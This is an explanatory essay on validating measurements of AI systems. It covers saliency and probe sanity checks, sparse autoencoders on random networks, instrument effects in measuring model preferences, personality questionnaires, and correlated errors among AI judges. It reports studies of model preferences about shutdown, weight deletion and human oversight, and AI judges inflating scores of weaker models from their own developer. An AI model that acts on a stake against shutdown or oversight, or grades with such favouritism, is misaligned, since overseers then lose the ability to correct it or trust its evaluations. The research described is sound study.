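Many methods did badly. *Guided backpropagation*, for example, produced maps that hardly depended on the weights or the training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave similar-looking maps whether the network had learned from correct or random labels. Numerical similarity measures sometimes distinguished maps that looked alike, so a tester should choose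 the measure before seeing the results.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the weight test because its result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even a good method may highlight that object for both the trained and the random network. The study therefore used pictures with two objects and trained different networks to identify different ones. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object each network had learned to identify, and their maps for a random network looked different.

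The two-object test is more informative in one respect, because the tester knows how the maps should differ as well as that they should differ. But it is also easier to pass, because a method could respond to the weights enough to pick out the right object and still be wrong about which parts of that object mattered.

### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotion. The analysis covered many places but didn't correct for the number of tests. With 1,000 places and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 will seem to respond by chance.

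*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for examining neural networks often produce similar results, and recommends random networks as a check. Many of its examples involve *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's *activations*, the numbers that the network calculates while processing it. A test with random networks can proceed as follows:

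1. **Choose the claim and a score.** For the claim that a network has learned to recognise whether film reviews are positive, the score could be a probe's accuracy on reviews it has not seen.
2. **Choose what to randomise.** Randomising every weight removes everything the network learned. To find out what the later layers add, keep the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word at the start, and randomise the rest. Shuffling the labels shows whether the probe can succeed without any real connection between the reviews and the labels.
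3. **Repeat the whole analysis on many random networks.** This includes training a new probe for each one.
4. **Count how many random networks score at least as well as the real one.** With B random networks, of which k do so, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). If three out of 100 do, it is 4/101, or about .04. At least 19 random networks are needed to reach .05.
5. **Report the gap between the real network and the random ones.** The gap between the real network and guessing answers a different question.

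The *Dead Salmons* study followed this approach in three experiments, each with 100 random networks. BERT and Pythia are language models.

| What the probes predicted | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether film reviews were positive (BERT) | All layers did better | No layer did significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Accuracy was highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
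| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia, trained embeddings kept) | Even the embeddings did much better | The final layers did clearly better |

Probes on random networks can do well because much of the information is already in the words. A review containing "dreadful" is probably negative, and a random network scrambles the activations for "dreadful" without erasing them. In the experiment with places, a probe predicted about 45% of the variance in location from the embeddings alone, and still predicted about 38% after they had passed through random layers.

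The result for film reviews shows that a probe's success is poor evidence that BERT *learned* to extract information about whether a review is positive. The result doesn't show that BERT lacks this information. The gap between BERT and the random networks also grew in later layers, so a larger test might find a difference.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A single number among a network's activations often responds to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It approximates the activations as a sum of *features*:

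activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each z measures how active the corresponding feature is. Most z's are zero for any given word.

Researchers often judge the features with an *automatic interpretability score*. One language model reads passages where a feature is active and describes what they have in common, such as "words about economic growth". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The score measures how accurate those predictions are.

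*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on random versions of those models. Some random versions had every weight replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Others kept the trained embeddings or were the model as it was before training. The automated interpretability scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for small models.

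As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word in a trained model's input with random noise, using new noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The score therefore depends on whether activations carry consistent information about the text, but in large models barely on whether the network has learned anything.

The features of random and trained networks did differ. Those from random networks were often active on a single word, such as "small" or "trainers", which makes them very easy to describe. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found only small similarities between the features of a trained Pythia model and those of a randomised one. The main failure is therefore in the score, which is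 itself an instrument, and not necessarily in the autoencoder.

Heap and colleagues suggest a possible reason why random networks have describable features. Suppose the activations are already a sum of a few features. Multiplying them by a matrix of random weights, W, gives

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions change, but the same features are active on the same words. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In toy experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open how much this explains their results.

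### Randomising the tool

A tester can also randomise the tool and leave the network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so that the features each autoencoder found could be checked against the true ones. When some features were much more common than others, as is typical of real networks, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

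They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. One of these autoencoders scored .88 for interpretability, compared with .90 for a normal one. The constrained autoencoders also did about as well as normal ones when researchers used the features to edit a model's answers.

Training could still change directions kept "close to random". Each could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot when thousands of features can all adjust. Fixing the directions completely made a clearer difference. In one comparison, it reduced the share of variance reproduced from .85 with normal training to .58, compared with .79 when directions were kept close to random. Editing scores fell from .72–.74 to .57–.62. But accuracy at identifying a concept from the single best feature stayed at .70, perhaps because some of the tens of thousands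 of features will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs".

Other results are more favourable. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared learned features with the same number of random ones on a set of matching tasks, under a rule fixed in advance, and concluded that the learned features produced the good results. The comparison was imperfect because 11% of the random features were never active in a calibration sample. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested a method that looks for features in a network's raw activations without an autoencoder. In randomised versions of three language models, the method found 0, 0 and 11 of the 175 features it looked for. This control used only one random version of each model,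 but it shows that a feature-finding method can largely pass such a test.

### Do the tools agree with themselves?

If a model has one correct set of features, two autoencoders trained on it with the same data but different random starting weights should find much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared in one such comparison on Llama 3 8B. This comparison tests reliability, because the two autoencoders were trained in almost the same way.

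Retraining an autoencoder can expose features that come from chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a random version of the language model GPT-2 had high interpretability scores but did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder. A tester can therefore require that a feature both score well and reappear after retraining.

Two correct explanations can also disagree. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output is still correct, and concludes that A produces it. Another switches off A and concludes that B does. Both explanations are correct but incomplete, because either part is sufficient on its own.

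A different intervention would reveal this problem, though a randomised network would not. If the input is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which the explanation based only on B can't account for. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation based only on A. In large networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

### Preferences

Researchers who study the possible welfare of AI models try to measure what the models prefer. The results can affect decisions, since Anthropic has promised to question its models before retiring them and to publish their answers. But studies have used different prompts, models and outcomes, so it is hard to tell why their findings conflict.

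In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) changed only the instrument. He asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, five times with each of five instruments.

| Family | Instrument | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Forced choice | Choose between two described outcomes |
| Choice | Self-prediction | Predict which of the two it would choose |
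| Ramp | Numerical ramp | Collect points until a cost, graded in numbers, becomes too high |
| Ramp | Verbal ramp | Do the same with a cost graded in words |
| Price | Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome it would trade for another |

Hung averaged each instrument's scores across models and compared how the instruments ordered the 15 outcomes. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at .99, and the two ramps at .86. But forced choice correlated at −.29 with the verbal ramp and .01 with the numerical one. AI benchmarks can cluster by scoring format in a similar way.

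With only 15 outcomes, these correlations are imprecise. If we treat the outcomes as a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −.5 to .5 for the estimate of .01, and from about −.7 to .26 for the estimate of −.29. Moderate agreement between the families is therefore possible, but agreement as close as that within each family is unlikely.

Hung warns that the negative correlation could come from a sign error, with one instrument's scores running the wrong way. He had set the direction of every score in advance, so that a higher score meant a model was more willing to accept the outcome. But both negative correlations in the study involve the verbal ramp, and he had to write its wording for favourable outcomes himself. A complete reversal seems unlikely to me, because correcting it would turn the verbal ramp's .86 correlation with the numerical ramp into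 −.86. An error that affected only some outcomes is easier to imagine. Neither error would explain the .01 correlation, which doesn't involve the verbal ramp.

### How much of a preference comes from the instrument

Hung also asked how much of the difference *between models* depends on the instrument. He could do this for only five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes had left too many gaps in the data. After putting the scores on a common scale, he separated two sources of variance. One, at 0.0279, consists of differences between models' preferences that stay the same across instruments. The other, at 0.1963, consists of differences that change with the instrument. The instrument's share is

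0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

Some of this share could have come from imprecise scoring. To check, Hung simulated 200 studies in which all five instruments measured the same preferences. The simulated share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. The share in his actual study stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when he left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that the ramps did not grade by intensity.

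The 87.6% leaves out random error and everything the five models had in common, so it does not mean that instruments cause 87.6% of all variation in the answers. Random error had a variance of 0.3279. With *i* instruments and *r* repetitions of each, the share of variance in a model's average profile that reflects stable preferences is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/i + 0.3279/(i × r))

This gives about 5% for one instrument used once and 35% for Hung's design. Repeating a single instrument indefinitely would raise the share only to 12.4%, because repetition removes the last term but not the one before it. Reaching 80% with five repetitions would take about 38 instruments, if they varied as much as these five.

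The average also combines very different figures for different outcomes. For human oversight, the figure was 89%, so the instruments largely agreed on how the five models differed. For weight deletion, memory across conversations, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation, it was zero. Hung points out that the zeros show only that these instruments could not distinguish the models on these outcomes, not that the models are indifferent to them.

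### Personality questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, report the most favourable results for giving personality tests to language models. They gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, about the same five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They repeated this with 1,250 combinations of instructions and short character descriptions, such as a description of someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter.

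The convergent test was the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait. For discriminant validity, that correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least .40 on average. This criterion gives some protection against a tendency to agree with everything. The questionnaires met the standards for some models under some prompts, and did better with larger models and those trained to follow instructions. Prompts that asked for more or less of a trait changed both the scores and the social media posts that the models wrote.

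These are good results, but the correlations are across prompts given to one model. They show that a description which leads a model to give extraverted answers on one questionnaire tends to do the same on the other. The questionnaires are then measuring the character the model is playing, and a model could play characters consistently without having a personality of its own. Both questionnaires also use the same method, ratings of short statements, and a model's scores could match because the statements mean similar things.

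Reversed items are a simple check on such answers. Suppose a model rates "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). If it gives one a 5, it should give the other about a 1, so the ratings should add up to about 6. If it gives both a 4, the ratings add up to 8, and the model is partly just agreeing. Scoring "I am quiet" in reverse turns its 4 into a 2, and the two scores then average to a neutral 3. This average hides the inconsistency, so testers should also look at the separate ratings.

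*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the relations between questionnaire answers and underlying traits differed substantially between models and people. A score that indicates extraversion in a person may therefore indicate something else in a model.

### Do the answers match behaviour?

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models described their personalities consistently, but that these descriptions did not consistently predict their behaviour in five tasks. When the descriptions and behaviour were related, the relationship often differed from the one seen in people.

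One possible reason is that the questionnaires were written for humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 statements about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. He gave them to 25 models, 30 times each, and found five traits that the answers measured with high reliability (at least .93). He then had 151 people and several AI judges rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour.

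The people and the AI judges agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of .51. But the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40. Correcting for random error in the human ratings left the other four correlations near zero, so noisy ratings can't explain the gap.

This result is compatible with the favourable one because the two studies made different comparisons. Serapio-García and colleagues changed the character a model was playing and found that its answers and writing changed too. Contreras compared different models and found that their answers were weak evidence of how their behaviour differed.

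### Three readings of a failure

Two instruments may disagree about a model's preferences or traits for at least three reasons. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) raises similar possibilities for personality questionnaires: the test may be flawed, personality may work differently in models, or models may not have a personality.

| Explanation | What to check | Result that would support it |
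|---|---|---|
| At least one instrument is bad | Change the property by a known amount | One instrument's readings don't change as they should |
| The instruments measure different properties | Add more instruments of each kind | Varied instruments agree within each kind but not between kinds, and each kind predicts different things |
| There is no stable property to measure | Change details that shouldn't matter, such as wording or the order of options | Readings from instruments that passed the first check change substantially |

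For Contreras's questionnaire, a tester could train copies of one model to write longer or shorter answers, confirm that the answers differ in length, and check whether the copies also rate their own verbosity differently. The training examples should not mention verbosity. Instructing a model to be verbose, instead of training it, would also tell it how to fill in the questionnaire.

If the ratings did not change, the questionnaire would be a bad measure of behaviour, but it could still be a good measure of how models describe themselves. That might matter to someone studying what models tell their users. So the first two explanations can both be right, depending on what the tester wanted to measure.

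Hung's results for weight deletion could fit any of the three explanations. Models differed considerably from one another, but how they differed depended on the instrument. Forced choice and a ramp might measure different things, such as which outcome a model ranks higher and how large a cost it will accept. Or models might have no settled preference, so that each prompt produces a new one. Hung planned to vary the wording within each instrument, which could have helped separate these explanations, but used only one wording.

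## Testing AI models used as judges and annotators

People also use AI models as instruments. A language model may grade other models' answers or label news articles, and an image model may estimate forest cover from satellite pictures. These instruments are harder to test than a thermometer because nobody directly specified how their readings should depend on what they measure.

### Instruments that learn from data

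The maker of a thermometer decides in advance how the instrument converts an observation into a reading, justifies this with physics and calibrates the result. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, contrasts this with instruments that learn the conversion from examples. The readings of these learned instruments depend on the training data and on choices such as which mistakes the training penalises most, so two systems trained to measure the same quantity can give systematically different readings.

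A model trained mostly on summer pictures may underestimate forest cover in winter, when many trees are bare. Season is then an unintended nuisance factor. A second model trained on the same pictures would probably make the same error, and users might not know that the two models share data. Žliobaitė points out that doctors who use image models often can't see the training data and don't know how the models fail outside the setting where developers tested them. Explaining individual outputs doesn't solve this, because knowing which pixels influenced a reading doesn't tell a doctor whether the reading is right.

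Testers can't list every step between the target and a learned instrument's reading, so they can't trace all the causes of error that such instruments share. This makes it more important to measure how often the instruments make the same mistakes.

Learned instruments are also easy to change. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) notes that economists can now vary the model, the prompt and the definition to produce many measures of one concept, and that these measures may support different conclusions. A researcher who tries prompts until the result looks right is following the same stopping rule that Birge suspected physicists of using when they measured the speed of light.

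### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In the simplest case, two judges label answers "good" or "bad", the two labels are equally common, and each judge is right with probability *a*. If their errors are independent, the judges agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

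agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If the judges agree on 82% of answers, their accuracy *a* is 90%, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. An accuracy of 10% would produce the same agreement rate, so the tester has to assume that the judges do better than guessing.

Judges usually differ in accuracy, and one agreement rate can't reveal two accuracies. Three judges give three agreement rates, which is enough. Let c = 2a − 1, so that c is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Two independent judges agree on a share (1 + c₁c₂)/2 of the items, and solving for the first judge gives

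c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

where A₁₂ is the agreement between judges 1 and 2. If the three rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, then c₁² is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others.

The full method also covers more than two labels and judges that make one kind of mistake more often than another. It describes each judge with a *confusion matrix*, a table that shows, for each correct label, how often the judge gives each possible label. The software estimates these tables from provisional answers, such as the majority vote, then uses them to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct. It repeats both steps until the results settle. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied this method to two language models that classified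 code comments, using 400 human labels as the starting point.

All of this requires the judges' errors to be independent given the truth. Among bad answers, knowing that the first judge called one good must not help predict whether the second judge did too. Difficult items can break this condition even for unrelated judges, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that the Dawid–Skene method does not account for differences in item difficulty.

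### When judges share errors

Suppose again that two judges agree on 82% of items, but that both are wrong together on 20%. They are then both right on 62%. On the remaining 18% exactly one of them is right, which adds 9% to each judge's accuracy if they are equally good. Their accuracy is therefore 71%, not 90%. In general,

average accuracy = (1 + agreement)/2 − share of items on which both are wrong

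In this example, assuming independence sets the last term, the probability that both judges are wrong, at 1%. Without an assumption about that probability, 82% agreement means that average accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for language models, because the models share training text and methods, and gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

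Adding a third judge can make the estimates worse. Suppose judges 1 and 3 are copies of one model that is right 75% of the time, and judge 2 is an unrelated model that is right 85% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 2 on 67.5% of items. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 67.5% for judge 2, which is actually the best judge. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a less extreme case, in which two of three judges share much of their training data. In that case, assuming independence leads to the wrong label even when the tester knows each judge's true error rates.

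Agreement can also be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Two judges that each call a random 90% of answers good will agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 0 for these two judges, and (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = .64 in the earlier example, where the labels were equally common. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected statistic. But kappa doesn't reveal shared errors either. In the earlier example, it is .64 whether the judges are 90% or 71% accurate.

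### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on the other leaderboard, where questions had up to ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

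Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that agree on the right answer both count as mistaken. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a separate baseline for each question from how often other models' wrong answers match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adjusted its baseline for each model's tendency to choose certain options, and compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. Models from the two developers were confident in the wrong answers they shared, but one comparison included only 12 questions that both models got wrong and was not statistically significant.

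The baseline matters more for explaining why models make the same mistakes than for deciding whether to trust them as judges. If two judges choose the same tempting wrong answer, their agreement is misleading whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues also used a regression to find out which factors affect how often two models choose the same wrong answer. The table shows how much each factor added to that rate.

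| Factor | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Using models from different developers therefore removes only a small part of the problem. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Shared training data is an obvious possible explanation, but developers often keep their data private, so researchers have to use developer and architecture as proxies for it.

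The link with accuracy also appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs that had trusted labels. The effective number comes from the formula in the section on choosing instruments. Open-weight models are models anyone can download.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
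|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | .20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | .42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | .56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open-weight models and all six of the others | 78% | .19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their errors were more strongly correlated than those of the three Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of this correlation, which hardly changed when they adjusted for how difficult each pair was for the open-weight models.

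Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent. With a correlation of .56 between their errors, they are both wrong on about 4.8%. They then agree on 93.5% of pairs, and someone who assumed independence would infer from this agreement that each judge has an error rate of 3.4%, less than half the real one.

The last row shows that a larger effective number doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The weak and strong judges made largely different errors, but a majority vote gives every judge equal weight, so the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the best three models.

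### What shared errors do to panels

Testers often combine several judges, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72% of the time, the same as the best single judge. It should have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent after accounting for difficulty, as measured by human disagreement. The errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered that number to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised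 the average correlation to .46.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them, whereas Kohli's model of independent judges predicted about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was wrong on 37% of the other items. A tester with little money for human labels could spend more on items where judges disagree, but should also check some of the unanimous ones.

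Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. This comparison favours people because the answer key came from the same annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

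More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than the simple majority. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the figure only to 72.2%.

Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes small differences look significant. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers, each judged by ten models, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better answers. In one category of tasks, treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of draws, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation. The gap almost vanished for mathematics.

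### When judge and subject are related

A judge can also share errors with the model it is grading. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, a weaker model answers 60% correctly, and both are right on 55%, so both are wrong on 15%. A tester who uses the judge's answers as the answer key will mark the model right whenever the two match. If the judge and the model give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both miss, the model's score is 55 + 9 = 64%, four points too high.

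Kim and colleagues found this pattern on real leaderboard data. Judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. The judges also lowered the scores of stronger models, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the judge's own answer is wrong.

Human ratings can reveal such favouritism. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rescored a sample of work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The judge's scores were higher than the human ones by 0.33 points for GPT and 0.15 for Claude. The 0.18-point difference was not statistically significant (p = .07), but that is only weak evidence that the judge was fair. In the study of personality and behaviour described earlier, Contreras made human ratings the main standard because AI judges might share biases with the models they rate.

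Several judges can also agree when the material they are judging is distorted. Many tests of AI agents use a language model to play the customer, and Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played that role. Every judge who reads such a conversation sees the same unrealistic customer, just as every microscope showed the same damaged bacteria.

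Checking whether a judge gives the same scores when run again is an even weaker test. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes using a language model to score whether AI advice follows policy and fits the evidence. It reports that the model gave the same scores in two runs, which shows reliability. As Tempest-Walters acknowledges, the approach is circular, since the instrument and the thing it measures are the same kind of system.

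### Telling different qualities apart

Judges also need to give different marks to answers that differ in the quality they are rating. AI judges, like human raters, can show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this in 12 models that marked essays on several traits. After allowing for differences in writers' ability, marks for different traits still correlated at .26 on average, ranging from .15 to .49 across judges.

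It is unclear whether people do better than AI models, because correlations for the same human raters ranged from .00 to .26 under one statistical calibration and from .36 to .59 under another. The study therefore treats comparisons between different calibrations as uninterpretable, including the one it had planned.

### A study with simulated students

In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) ran both tests on an instrument that grades how well students work with AI. It scores three skills separately: framing a vague task, judging the AI's output and steering it towards something better. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) graded the same 40 transcripts, which gives a multitrait-multimethod matrix with skills as traits and graders as methods.

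Grades for the same skill from different graders correlated at .49 on average. Grades for different skills correlated at .08 when they came from the same grader and .06 when they came from different graders. This is a very good result by Campbell and Fiske's standards, but the answers were written by GPT-4o-mini, which was told to simulate students who were strong or weak at each skill.

Because the students were simulated, the researchers could set their skills independently and knew that the correct correlation between different skills was about zero. The observed correlation of .08 leaves little room for a halo effect. In a group of 20 simulated students who were either strong or weak at everything, the correlation rose to .41, as it should.

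The agreement between graders is less convincing. It is an average of .57 for framing, .67 for judging and .21 for steering. For judging, a program selected which planted mistakes a student noticed, so the graders only had to recognise a difference built into the data. A single correlation as small as the steering figure could easily be due to chance with 40 transcripts. Apartsin and Aperstein attribute the low steering figure to the narrow range of steering grades.

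One of the graders, GPT-4o-mini, also wrote the answers, and GPT-4o comes from the same developer. If GPT-4o-mini writes longer answers when told to be good at framing, and all three graders reward length, their framing grades would agree and would hardly correlate with the other skills, without measuring framing. The matrix exposes a bias that affects every skill, but it can't separate a bias specific to one skill from the skill itself. Apartsin and Aperstein have prepared a study in which three human experts will grade the 40 transcripts, which would be a much better test.

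### An instrument with nine dimensions

Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, tested an instrument for rating how AI systems work through decision problems. One model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, rated each response on nine dimensions, such as content quality and hallucination control, by answering six questions per dimension. The responses came from AI systems, which the instrument is meant to measure, so the subjects were real, unlike the simulated students.

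Doleh and colleagues checked whether the six questions within each dimension hung together, and rewrote those that did not. After seven rounds of revision, all nine dimensions had a reliability of at least .77. Several parts still fell short of the standards they had set:

| Part of the instrument | Problem |
|---|---|
| Content quality | The six answers did not fit a single underlying dimension well enough |
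| Sixth question on hallucination control | It was too weakly related to the other five (a loading of .315, against a minimum of .40) |
| Tool execution | In an early version, it penalised responses for not using tools when none were available |
| Tool execution and process-outcome alignment | In a test of 594 responses, average scores were close to the maximum and did not differ between simple and complex tasks |

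The tool execution problem is a nuisance factor because scores depended on whether tools were available, not on how well the AI used them. Rewriting the questions raised the average score from 3.0 to 4.8 out of 5. But Doleh and colleagues have not yet compared matched responses with and without tools, so the revised scale might simply give nearly every response a high score.

Despite its title, the study includes no convergent test and no divergent test between dimensions. No second instrument measured the same responses, and the results don't show how strongly the nine scores correlated. A single model answered all six questions in each dimension, so its overall judgment of a response could have produced much of the consistency.

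Doleh and colleagues report that scores changed with the complexity of the task, which they take as a sign of sensitivity, but divergent validity also requires the change to go in the right direction. In the same test of 594 responses, content quality rose from 4.5 on simple tasks to 4.9 on complex ones. Most people would expect answers to get worse as tasks get harder. Perhaps complex tasks produce longer answers and the judge rewards length. A tester could check this by comparing answers of equal length.

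### A procedure for testing a judge

1. Write down what each label means, with examples of borderline cases, and how large an error would matter. Fix the model version and the prompt before looking at the results.
2. Choose judges with different origins. A different company name is not enough, so include something that works differently, such as a person, or a program that runs the code instead of reading it.
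3. Draw a random sample of the real items and ask two people to label each one without seeing the judges' labels. People make shared mistakes too, so look closely at the items where they disagree.
4. Use the sample to work out each judge's accuracy and how often each pair of judges is wrong together. With 200 items and two judges that are 92% accurate, independence predicts about one shared error. Finding ten would be clear evidence of a common cause. The estimate of each judge's accuracy would still have a margin of about ±4 percentage points.
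5. Create items with known differences. Insert a factual error into a good answer without changing its length or style, and check that the mark for accuracy falls while the mark for style stays the same. Then pad another answer with empty sentences and check that its marks don't rise.
6. Run negative controls, such as a blank answer and a good answer to a different question. For judges that compare answers, submit two identical ones, which should each win half the time. Kohli found that all nine judges tended to prefer the answer labelled A, even though the prompt warned them against this.
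7. Compare the judge's errors across the groups that matter, such as answers from its own developer's models and answers from others.

The human labels can also correct the final result. Suppose a model labels 10,000 news articles and classifies 30% of them as about economic uncertainty. In a random sample of 400, the model classifies 31% that way and people classify 24%. The model's figure is about 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 23%. Dell and Rambachan explain that this kind of correction works however the model is biased, because the tester measures the errors and needn't assume anything about their cause.

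The model improves the estimate more when it disagrees with people less often. If they disagree on 15% of the sample, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about ±3.8 points, hardly better than the ±4.2 from the 400 human labels alone. If they disagree on only 7%, the margin is about ±2.6. The correction also requires human labels for a random sample of the articles under study. If the labels come from another newspaper or an earlier decade, the tester has to assume that the model makes the same errors on both sets of articles. A new model version or prompt needs a new check.
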